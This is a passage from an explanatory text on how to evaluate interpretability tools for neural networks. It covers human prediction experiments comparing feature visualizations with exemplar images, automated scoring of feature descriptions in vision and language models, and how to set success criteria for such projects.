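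Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish prediction tasks from experiments in which people pick the better of two explanations. They call the latter a basic test of face validity, meaning whether an explanation looks right. A persuasive but false explanation is less likely to pass a prediction task, because it should lead people to wrong predictions.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied the task to units inside a convolutional neural network (CNN), whereas earlier studies had asked people to predict a model's final decision. In a typical trial, a participant sees nine images on one side of the screen that activate a unit strongly and nine on the other that activate it as little as possible. These explanatory images, which Borowski and colleagues call "reference images", are either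 feature visualizations or exemplars. Between them are two new photos, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant clicks the photo they think activates the unit strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns whether they were right.

For example, the strongly activating images might include a wasp, a road barrier and a scarf, all with yellow and black stripes, while the others show snow and open water. If the new photos show a striped rugby shirt and a white car, the participant should pick the shirt.

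### Photos did better than feature visualizations

Borowski and colleagues tested units from many layers of InceptionV1. In their first experiment, the ten participants were right about 50% of the time without explanatory images, which is close to chance. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with exemplars. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars and more often very confident. The difference was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with feature visualizations and 91% with exemplars. Even when people saw one explanatory image instead of 18, they did better with exemplars (73%) than with feature visualizations (64%).

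In the second experiment, experts, who were familiar with feature visualization or at least with convolutional networks, did no better than lay people. This may be because the task only requires people to compare images, which they can do without knowing how networks work. With 23 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Participants did only slightly better on units chosen for being easy to interpret, most of them from the Distill article, than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This partly addresses the worry that published galleries show only the best cases. But this comparison also had only ten participants, and Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right photo at all.

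Exemplars may have an unfair advantage, since the test images are also photos. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images. They add that people often claim feature visualizations show more precisely what a unit responds to, because an algorithm can leave out everything irrelevant. This is a good reply if the goal is to predict which photos will activate a unit, but it's less convincing if the goal is to find out which part of a photo matters. If a unit responds to feathers, its exemplars will mostly be photos of whole birds, and viewers can choose the right photo without noticing the feathers.

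### Covering part of a photo

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that should favor feature visualizations over exemplars. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so exemplars can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. A feature visualization might show only the eyes. Someone who knows that the unit responds to the eyes should be able to predict that covering them will reduce the activation more than covering an ear.

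The researchers took a photo that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90×90-pixel square covering a different place. In one copy, the square covered the place where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the place where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanatory images or none, with about 50 people in each condition. The researchers also repeated the 2020 comparison online and got the same result. Across both experiments, 323 crowdworkers took part.

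People were right 60% of the time without explanatory images, 67% with feature visualizations (the abstract gives 68%), and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of images. Feature visualizations had no significant advantage over exemplars. Combining five exemplars with four feature visualizations didn't improve accuracy further, and neither did blurring all but the most important patch of each exemplar, even though this showed participants where to look.

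Carelessness among participants probably doesn't explain the small gain, because the two first authors did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Participants who saw no explanatory images could plausibly have reached their score with simple strategies that require no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied region, such as blue sky.

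The task may have been too hard to reveal everything people had learned. A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters, and in some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that feature visualizations are better than photos at isolating what causes a unit to respond.

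It also suggests why the exemplars succeeded in the 2020 task. The right photo there often looks like the exemplars, so viewers can match them by overall appearance. In the occlusion task, both options are copies of the same photo, and the exemplars' advantage disappeared. This isn't proof, because all the gains were so small that a ten-point advantage could hardly have shown up.

### Larger networks and less extreme photos

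InceptionV1 was already an old network, and larger ones might have units that are easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need to represent several features in one of them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the 2020 task with nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

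Scale didn't make networks easier to predict. With exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they did slightly worse on the two newest designs than on InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none that large between the networks. People did better with exemplars than with feature visualizations for all seven networks that had both. One of the seven was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Its feature visualizations helped people more than those of the ordinary version, but less than exemplars did.

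People reached 80% accuracy on a test that the researchers had made as easy as they could. For each unit, they reserved the 180 most strongly activating photos as explanatory images and used the next 20 for the test. The training set holds about 1.28 million photos, so people were predicting the unit's response to photos in the top 0.02% by activation.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the test photos from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. A photo at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photos, though nearly 13,000 others activate it more. Moving to the 99th percentile was enough to reduce accuracy sharply with exemplars and almost to chance with feature visualizations. The units that people understood well in the easy task weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder tasks.

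The harder test might be unfair if units respond to one thing at the extreme and to another at moderate activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel plotted the activations of 15 units and found one peak with smoothly tapering ends, rather than a separate bump for the strongest activations. They took this to mean that the harder photos belong to the same kind of behaviour. That doesn't quite follow, because two overlapping groups can form a single peak. A unit could respond most to dogs' faces and a little less to shaggy rugs without a visible gap between the two. In that case, the exemplars would leave out the rugs, and a viewer who relied on them would still misunderstand most of what the unit does.

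### Using a simple alternative as the reference

Viewers scored ten points lower with feature visualizations than with exemplars, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. If they had compared feature visualizations only with no pictures, they would have reported a gain of about 32 points and could reasonably have called the method a success.

A reference visualization can be any simple alternative that a researcher could use instead, preferably one that takes less computation. It doesn't have to be right about the network. Finding exemplars for a network takes one pass through the dataset, while Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel needed between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card to make one batch of feature visualizations. If the slower method doesn't help viewers predict the network better than the faster one, there is little reason to use it for that task.

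A researcher could compare a coloured map of the maze network with two simple alternatives, a plain display of the layer's channels and the maze alone. The maze alone is included because people may be able to predict the mouse's behaviour just from where the walls and the cheese are. The researcher could show three groups 20 mazes with the path the mouse took in each, then ask them to predict for 50 new mazes whether it will turn towards the cheese or the corner. One group would see only the mazes, one would also see the coloured map, and one would also see the plain display of channels.

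Suppose people predict the network correctly 70% of the time with the maze alone, 76% with the coloured map and 78% with the plain display of the channels. The coloured map improves on the maze alone by 6 points, but colouring the channels adds nothing to simply displaying them. A researcher who didn't test people with the maze alone would credit the map with information that anyone can see in the input.

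The result would apply only to predicting the mouse's turns. The coloured map might still do better if people had to predict the effect of editing an activation, or it might suggest hypotheses that the plain display doesn't. Beating a simple alternative also doesn't make a picture faithful, since the sentences that misled researchers about the BERT neuron were exemplars too.

### What a correct prediction can hide

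People can make correct predictions without understanding what a unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do so by a process of elimination. It repeated the task with two networks from the 2023 study, keeping the weakly activating explanatory images but replacing the strongly activating ones with photos from the middle of each unit's activation range. These photos should give almost no information about what activates the unit.

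Participants should now have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. For instance, if several of the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photos does too, a participant can choose the other photo without knowing anything else about the unit.

The new baselines affect comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because most of the differences between networks in the 2023 study weren't significant. The six-point difference between the baselines is more solid, and it means that a raw accuracy of 80% can reflect more knowledge about one network than about another.

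Whether elimination is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. The weakly activating images are part of the explanation, and it's useful to know that a unit doesn't respond to corn. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said these images were important to their decisions. But someone who can only rule out corn can't say what the unit detects, which is usually what a researcher wants to learn from an exploratory picture.

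Matching by appearance is harder to rule out. A later machine score based only on how similar the images look correlates with people's accuracy, so people may also be relying on visual similarity. Matching could also work for a network with random weights, whose units might respond to simple patterns such as fine vertical stripes. A researcher could run the task on a trained and a randomized network to see whether the picture improves predictions more for the trained one.

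Extreme examples also make vague explanations look good. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to evaluate a verbal explanation of a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate it most and ask whether the explanation fits them. This measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers. Suppose a neuron responds only to Dalmatians, and people see its top nine inputs with the explanation "animal". All nine fit, so recall is perfect. But if only 20 out of 1,000 animal photos activate the neuron, the explanation is wrong for the other 980.

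A prediction task should catch this mistake, because one of its two options doesn't activate the unit. But if that option is a lake, a viewer who has only concluded "animal" can still answer correctly. Choosing between a Dalmatian and a Labrador would be a much better test. Testing explanations on more than the strongest activations is also expensive, though *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to do so with crowdworkers for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The study used this approach to compare five methods of explaining neurons in vision networks.

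### Features instead of units

Some units respond to several unrelated things, so when viewers predict poorly, the researcher may have chosen the wrong thing to explain. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with features that a second algorithm had learned from a whole layer, and found that people could interpret the learned features more easily.

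The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoder features from six vision networks. It also replaced the choice between two photos with tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine exemplars, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each exemplar. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photo, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

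To score a click, Colin and colleagues use a heatmap of the new photo. They take p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the value at the click, and p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. If a feature is active in only a small region of the photo, p_μ might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.75. If the feature is spread over half the photo, p_μ might be 0.5, and a click at the same p scores 0.9.

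The expected score from random clicking depends on the feature, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance. It is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Even without an explanation, people may do better than random clicking by choosing the main object, as the simple strategies did in the occlusion task. Scores from a group that sees only the new photo would therefore be a better baseline than the formula.

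Unlike the 2023 study, this one found clear differences between networks. ViT-B, which was trained on labelled photos, had the best scores. The four foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data for many uses, scored lower on both tasks. Features that were active in a small region were easier to understand, and the bias in random clicks can't explain this, because it works against such features. The scores did not correlate significantly with how well the networks classified images or separated objects. With only six networks, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate trade-off between performance and interpretability.

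Colin and colleagues showed every participant feature visualizations and exemplars together, so their study can't show which of them helped, and it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that exemplars help more. The feature visualizations came from MaCo, a newer method than the one in the 2020 experiments. Testing MaCo visualizations and exemplars separately would show whether the newer visualizations help as much as exemplars do.

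### Features and graphs from language models

Tests on language models use pieces of text instead of explanatory images. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an intruder test on sparse autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. The judge sees five short texts and must find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The activating words are highlighted in the other four texts, and random words are highlighted in the intruder.

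Across 56 features, the human judges were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. They were right more than 80% of the time on about a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time on one in seven. The judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew the method well and had an interest in the result, so independent judges should repeat the test.

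Judges' accuracy fell less with weaker activations than it had for images. Their accuracy on the lowest tenth of activations was up to 20 points below that on the highest, but still clearly above chance. One likely reason is that all four activating texts came from the same tenth, so judges who had to recognize weak activations also saw weak examples. In the 2023 image study, the explanatory images always came from the extreme end, so showing examples from the whole range might help viewers of images too.

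The intruder test may also allow a shortcut similar to elimination. Features often activate on several neighbouring words, whereas random highlights are scattered, so a judge might find the intruder by its layout without reading the words. A simple control would be to replace every word with a dash and keep the highlights in place. If people still find the intruder more often than the 20% expected by chance, the real baseline is higher than 20%.

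*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test closer to the original prediction task. Three people read a verbal explanation of a feature and chose which of two texts activated it. The two texts were similar in meaning, so knowing the general topic wasn't enough. With the best method's explanations, people chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of 50 features (87%). This figure is their accuracy, not their improvement over people who saw no explanation.

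Attribution graphs, which show how features in a language model contribute to a particular output, are closer to the pictures that researchers now explore. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that all earlier work of this kind relied on ad hoc human interpretation of each feature's role. Its system groups features automatically and uses language models to write and score the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) also uses a language model to group the features, and reports that its groups score as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability. In 97 of 100 prompts for a two-step reasoning task, the system found a group for the intermediate step.

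Neither of these scores measures whether a person who has seen the graph can predict the language model better. A test of that would need to compare viewers of the graph with people who have seen only the prompt and the question. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph shows a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researcher asks both groups what the model will answer if California features replace the Texas ones. Viewers of the graph will probably say "Sacramento", but so will many people who haven't seen it. The graph would be more likely to improve predictions on prompts where the model takes an unexpected route, such as going straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" without using the Texas features.

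### When confidence and accuracy part

Asking people whether a picture is clear takes much less effort than testing their predictions, but the two methods can give different results. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive feature visualizations seemed as explanations of photos that strongly activate a unit. The ratings varied greatly between people and were neutral on average, even though the visualizations had raised prediction accuracy well above chance. Ratings improved significantly after the experiment for only one of the three units rated. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable, so people may learn something from a picture that they can't put into words or don't recognize as understanding.

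The opposite error is more dangerous for exploratory work. In the 2023 study, more confident answers based on exemplars were also more often right for almost all the networks. With feature visualizations, this was true for two networks at most. For the others, people were about as likely to be wrong when they felt sure as when they were guessing.

In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people's confidence also didn't indicate which networks they understood best. The table gives the average confidence of people who described features, and the median scores for clicking in the right place and for agreement between different people's descriptions.

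| Network | Trained on | Click score (0–100) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both the click score and agreement. Confidence differed by at most 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while click scores differed by 15 points out of 100, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to click scores. The differences in confidence are too small to be strong evidence that DINOv2 makes people overconfident.

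People's trust can also rise when their understanding doesn't, as it did in the study of Bayesian optimisation. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not use a picture that exhausts or annoys them, even if it helps them predict. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people find intruders and rate how consistent each concept seems, and another 24 predict the model's output. With results from all three tasks, a researcher can see whether the concepts that people rate highly also help them predict.

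Someone exploring a network alone has no second group to compare with, but can still check their own confidence. Before looking at a unit's activations for 40 new photos, half of them chosen from the middle of its range, they could write down which photos they expect to activate it and how sure they are of each answer. If they are right 55% of the time both when sure and when unsure, their feeling of having understood the picture is not evidence that they can predict the unit's activations.

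## Can a model stand in for the human viewer?

A model can replace human viewers in some tests, but only if researchers have checked it against people on the same task and the same kind of picture. Researchers want a substitute mainly because human studies are expensive; the 2023 comparison of nine vision networks cost at least $12,000. Researchers have since used image-similarity models to do the prediction task, language models to score written descriptions, and vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to rate pictures.

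### Letting a similarity model do the prediction task

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task in which people predict which of two new photos will activate a unit more strongly. Its machine interpretability score replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model that scores how similar two images look. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match people's judgements.

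Let q⁺ be the new photo that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly. E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating explanatory images, and s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photo q and the images in a set E. The program computes

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ((Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) / α)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and α, set to 0.16, controls how confident the answers are. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new photos. (The paper multiplies by α instead of dividing. But DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no score could then exceed about 0.65, and many units score 0.99.)

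For the unit that responds to yellow and black stripes, suppose the rugby shirt has an average similarity of 0.40 to the strongly activating images and 0.20 to the weakly activating ones, and the white car's averages are 0.25 and 0.30. Then Δ⁺ is 0.20, Δ⁻ is −0.05, and p = σ(0.25/0.16), or about 0.83.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared this score with people's answers from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study. They had fitted only α to those answers, using 5% of the units. The machine and human scores correlated at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. About 30 people had judged each unit, so a unit that people get right 80% of the time could easily come out at 73% or 87% by chance. Because of this noise, they estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 across units. Simpler substitutes had failed on the same data, as the 2023 study found no meaningful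 relation between how well people understood a unit and either how rarely it was active or how much contrast its activation maps had.

They also predicted people's answers before collecting them. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between score and accuracy. Choosing only extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get, but people's accuracy was also close to the predicted values.

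DreamSim has no access to the network that the photos are supposed to explain, so the score estimates how well people would do on this task. It can't be used to tell whether they would notice what the unit responds to or only match the photos by overall appearance.

### What the score found in 835 networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks. Their project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), estimates that running the same comparison with human participants would have cost about a billion dollars. Networks that classified images better tended to have lower scores. A layer's width and its position in the network also affected the scores.

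They also followed one network, a ResNet-50, through 100 epochs, or passes through its training data. The average score rose sharply in the first epoch and then fell steadily while accuracy improved. The early rise is reassuring because it distinguishes the network with random weights from the same network after one epoch of training. The description scores for sparse autoencoders often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

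The ranking of networks is less certain, because a unit can score highly through elimination alone. Suppose a unit's strongly activating photos have nothing in common, so both new photos are equally similar to E⁺. If the weakly activating photos all show corn, and q⁻ has a similarity of 0.5 to them and q⁺ only 0.2, then p = σ(0.3/0.16), or about 0.87, although nothing in the photos indicates what activates the unit. Elimination helped people more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32. Recomputing all the scores with mid-range photos in place of E⁺ would show how much the ranking depends on elimination.

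### Scoring a description instead of a picture

For features in language models, one model, the explainer, writes a description from texts that activate the feature. A second model, the scorer, receives the description and takes one of several tests:

- In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
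- In detection, it sorts whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. It also reports rank correlations with human scores of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three methods therefore agree with human judgement to some extent, but may still differ from it considerably on a particular feature.

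Simulation uses the ordinary correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

where a is the real activation on a token, b is the predicted one, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Suppose a feature responds to Greek philosophers. The explainer could write "Greek philosophers" or the much broader "people's names", and the scorer predicts activations for two short sentences:

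| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "Greek philosophers" | Predicted from "people's names" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| taught | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plato | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| near | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Athens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maria | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| phoned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| about | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first sentence alone, both descriptions have a correlation of 0.98. When the second sentence is included, the right description has a correlation of 0.99 and the broad one 0.60. Detection would also miss the mistake if none of the non-activating texts contained a name.

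Both scores could greatly understate the error in ordinary text. If names make up one token in 50 and the feature is active on one in 10,000, the broad description predicts 200 active tokens for every token where the feature is actually active. A researcher who labels the feature's node "people's names" in an attribution graph would then expect it to matter for nearly every story, although it matters only for a few texts about philosophy.

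### Descriptions that cover half a feature

A description can also be too narrow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A test on 1,000 random tokens has a 90% chance of including no active tokens, in which case a scorer that always predicts "inactive" gets a perfect result, whatever the description. Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts only partly solves this. If half the activating texts mention Socrates and the other half Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" still scores 75%.

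Zhang and Wang think researchers should first decide what features are for. They want features to be "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one-to-one, so that crediting a feature with an effect has a clear meaning. To test whether descriptions capture how strongly a feature activates as well as whether it does, they show the scorer three texts with high, medium and low activation and ask it to put them in order, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

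A yes-or-no test can't detect an error about strength. If a feature activates at 10 on "Socrates" and 4 on "Plato", the description "strongest on Plato, weaker on Socrates" still gives the right yes-or-no answer for both names. In a controlled test with 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared correct descriptions with ones that swapped the strong and medium triggers. The correct description scored higher on the ordering test for all 80 features, but it scored higher on the yes-or-no tests for at most 22.

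They then applied it to more than 600 sparse autoencoders. The quarter of features that accounted for the largest share of activation did slightly worse than the rest, with 61.8% of orderings exactly right against 64.1%. The difference didn't appear in two of the seven autoencoder designs. In most of the work, one small language model both wrote the descriptions, in at most 15 words, and ordered the texts. But Zhang and Wang found the same tendency without a language model as judge. They trained 105 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, and in 71 of them the dominant features matched a single concept significantly less well.

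If this holds for the large models that researchers now study, it's a particular problem for graphs. A graph tends to show the features that contribute most to an output, so an average score over all features could make the graph's labels look more reliable than they are. Zhang and Wang also acknowledge that a good score supports a description but doesn't prove that the feature has only one meaning.

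### Scores that depend on the test set

A scorer might do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small. The software had usually cut each activating text to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation on the ninth. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating texts. The language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

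The 97.9% is uncertain because the stored tests don't include the marks, and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. When he assumed random positions for the marks in non-activating texts, the rule scored 88.0%, and its wins over the language models no longer significantly outnumbered its losses. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, still scored 96.9%.

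The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. As a control, Chen gives the scorer another feature's description. On ordinary text cut at random places, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right descriptions and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones, so it clearly used the descriptions. Without such a control, a score could come mostly from how somebody cut and marked the texts.

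The choice of texts can also change which features look well described. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring for about 250 features with different texts, explainers and wordings of the same description. They measured reliability with

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the typical scores of different features have a variance of 0.01 and repeated scores for the same feature have a variance of 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, and most of the apparent difference between two features is noise. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating examples from the same collection of texts, the ICC for simulation was about zero in both language models they tested. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the top ten in another, although the average score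 hardly changed.

Someone who explores a network by opening the best-described features first may be choosing them largely by luck. Average scores are safer, but even they don't support fine comparisons. In one model, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

These results are hard to reconcile with fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human scores. If two measurements have independent errors, their correlation can't exceed the square root of either one's reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues measured a reliability (ICC) of 0.35 for fuzzing in one model and 0.16 in the other when they drew new examples, which would limit the correlation to 0.59 and 0.40. The studies used different models, which may explain the discrepancy. People and models may also agree partly because they judge the same few examples,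 in which case both could be wrong about the feature in the same way.

### Models that rate pictures

Vision-language models can take the picture itself as input. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a pilot study of feature visualizations for 100 random sparse autoencoder features. Four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, were shown sets of four images without being told which of three methods had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear that common element was from 1 to 4. The people and both models gave the highest ratings to the paper's own method.

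That is encouraging but weak evidence that the models can replace people. With three methods, two judges choosing at random would both pick the people's favourite one time in nine. The ratings also measure only how clear the images look. A donut that appears in all four images would get a high rating from a person or a model, even if the feature responds to feathers.

Human ratings can be a poor standard for validating a model, because raters may disagree. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Manifestation Unit protocol, a standard format for storing researchers' findings about each part of a network. A language model uses these records to answer questions. For each of two image networks, nine people rated the written answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. The average single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC),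 a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was only about 0.06.

Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts giving lower ratings than beginners, and they see strong practical agreement because 76% to 78% of paired ratings were within one point of each other. But if every rater picked 3, 4 or 5 at random, 78% of pairs would be within one point, 33% would be identical and the average rating would be 4. In the study, 32% were identical and the averages were 4.01 and 4.05, so the agreement is about what chance would produce.

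Two language models rated the same kind of answers, and their bias depended on which quality they were rating. GPT-5.1 rated the answers' coherence nearly 0.8 points higher than people did, but their correctness 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. Claude Opus gave higher ratings than people on every quality. Subtracting a constant from a model's ratings therefore wouldn't make them match people's. The models rated text, and newer models may differ, but models that rate pictures will probably have similar problems. Prediction tasks give a better standard because each answer is right or wrong.

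A lineup is an exception, since a model can act as the viewer even if its judgments differ from people's, as long as nobody has adjusted it to the real picture. A model could also compare the real picture with 999 decoys, which no person would do, so a correct pick would give a p-value of 0.001. That would be good evidence that the real picture differs from the decoys, but not that a person can see the difference, since the model might respond to a faint change in contrast.

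### Agreement on new kinds of picture

A model that can stand in for human viewers of photos may fail for coloured activation maps. DreamSim's developers tuned it on people's judgements of image similarity. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel note that the machine interpretability score may need different settings even for feature visualizations. Nobody knows whether two maps that DreamSim rates as similar would lead a researcher to the same hypothesis.

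To test whether a model can stand in for people on the maze network, a researcher could ask people to predict the mouse's turns from 60 maps made with several colouring methods, and give the model the same task. The researcher should set the model up using some of the methods and compare it with people on the others. The researcher also has to compare their results within each method. Suppose people are right 90% of the time with one method and 60% with another, and the model is right 85% and 55% of the time. The overall correlation could be high even if the model's results didn't show which maps within a method people find difficult. The model could then help the researcher choose between the two methods, but not pick out a readable map.

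The target for a model's correlation with human judgments should be the correlation between two separate groups of people, because no substitute can be expected to match people better than they match one another. A model that does the task better than people isn't necessarily a better judge. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents formulas that measure how clear a unit's exemplars are and how many concepts they mix. In its user studies, these formulas often did better than the participants, and the paper concludes that computed measures can be more reliable than people. This helps in finding out whether the exemplars share a concept, but if a model can find the concept and people can't, the picture still isn't readable.

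### Optimizing against the judge

Researchers may be tempted to optimize for a score that is easy to compute. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel list training networks to have more interpretable units among the uses of their score. However, a network could raise its score without becoming easier to understand. The score uses only the photos at the extremes of a unit's activation range, so a unit could score well by responding most strongly to a few hundred nearly identical photos of stripes, however it behaved on the rest.

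Improving one measure can also make another worse. SemanticLens measurements showed that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made concepts clearer but produced more units that duplicate one another.

Even choosing the best of many pictures is a mild form of optimization. Suppose a researcher tries 100 colouring methods, people are right 70% of the time with each of them, and the model's estimates of that figure have a typical error of 7 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 typical errors too high, or roughly 88%. The researcher would think that method was excellent, but it is no better than the others and ranked first only because the model overestimated it the most.

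The machine interpretability score has remained fairly reliable under this kind of selection, because people did find the highest-scoring units easiest to interpret. Training a network to raise the score is a harder test, since training can exploit weaknesses in the score that ordinary units don't reveal. A researcher can still use the model to narrow 100 colouring methods to three, then test those three on people, using mazes that played no part in the selection.

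## How can a project set its success criteria before it starts?

Before a team builds a tool for exploring a neural network, it can decide who should use the tool, what those people should be able to do afterwards, and which results would count as failure, even though it can't know what the tool will reveal. Visualization researchers have long judged tools by how well they work in use, mostly in fields where users eventually find out if they were wrong. Someone exploring a network may never find out, so the team also needs tests on the network itself.

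### Four ways a tool can fail

Munzner (2009), in *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation*, divides the design of a tool into four levels, each of which can go wrong in its own way. For a tool that colours the maze network's activations, they might look like this:

| What can go wrong | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | Researchers don't need to see a whole layer at once | Interviews, and watching researchers work |
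| Wrong data | Distances across all 128 channels hide a signal that only 11 of them carry | Researchers using the tool for their own work |
| Wrong display | Viewers can't tell the colour for corridors from the colour for dead ends | A lab study of errors and time |
| Slow algorithm | The map takes a minute to respond to a brush stroke | Timings |

A mistake at one level spoils everything below it. Early tools for browsing the web drew the graph of links between pages because their designers assumed that people who felt lost online needed a map. People don't need that map to find a page, so even a beautiful one only gave them more to think about.

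The evidence also has to match the claim. Timings can't show that a display is clear, and a lab study in which researchers set the tasks can't show that anyone needs to do them. The survey and interview behind Davis's prototype address the first level, but two responses are very little evidence even for that.

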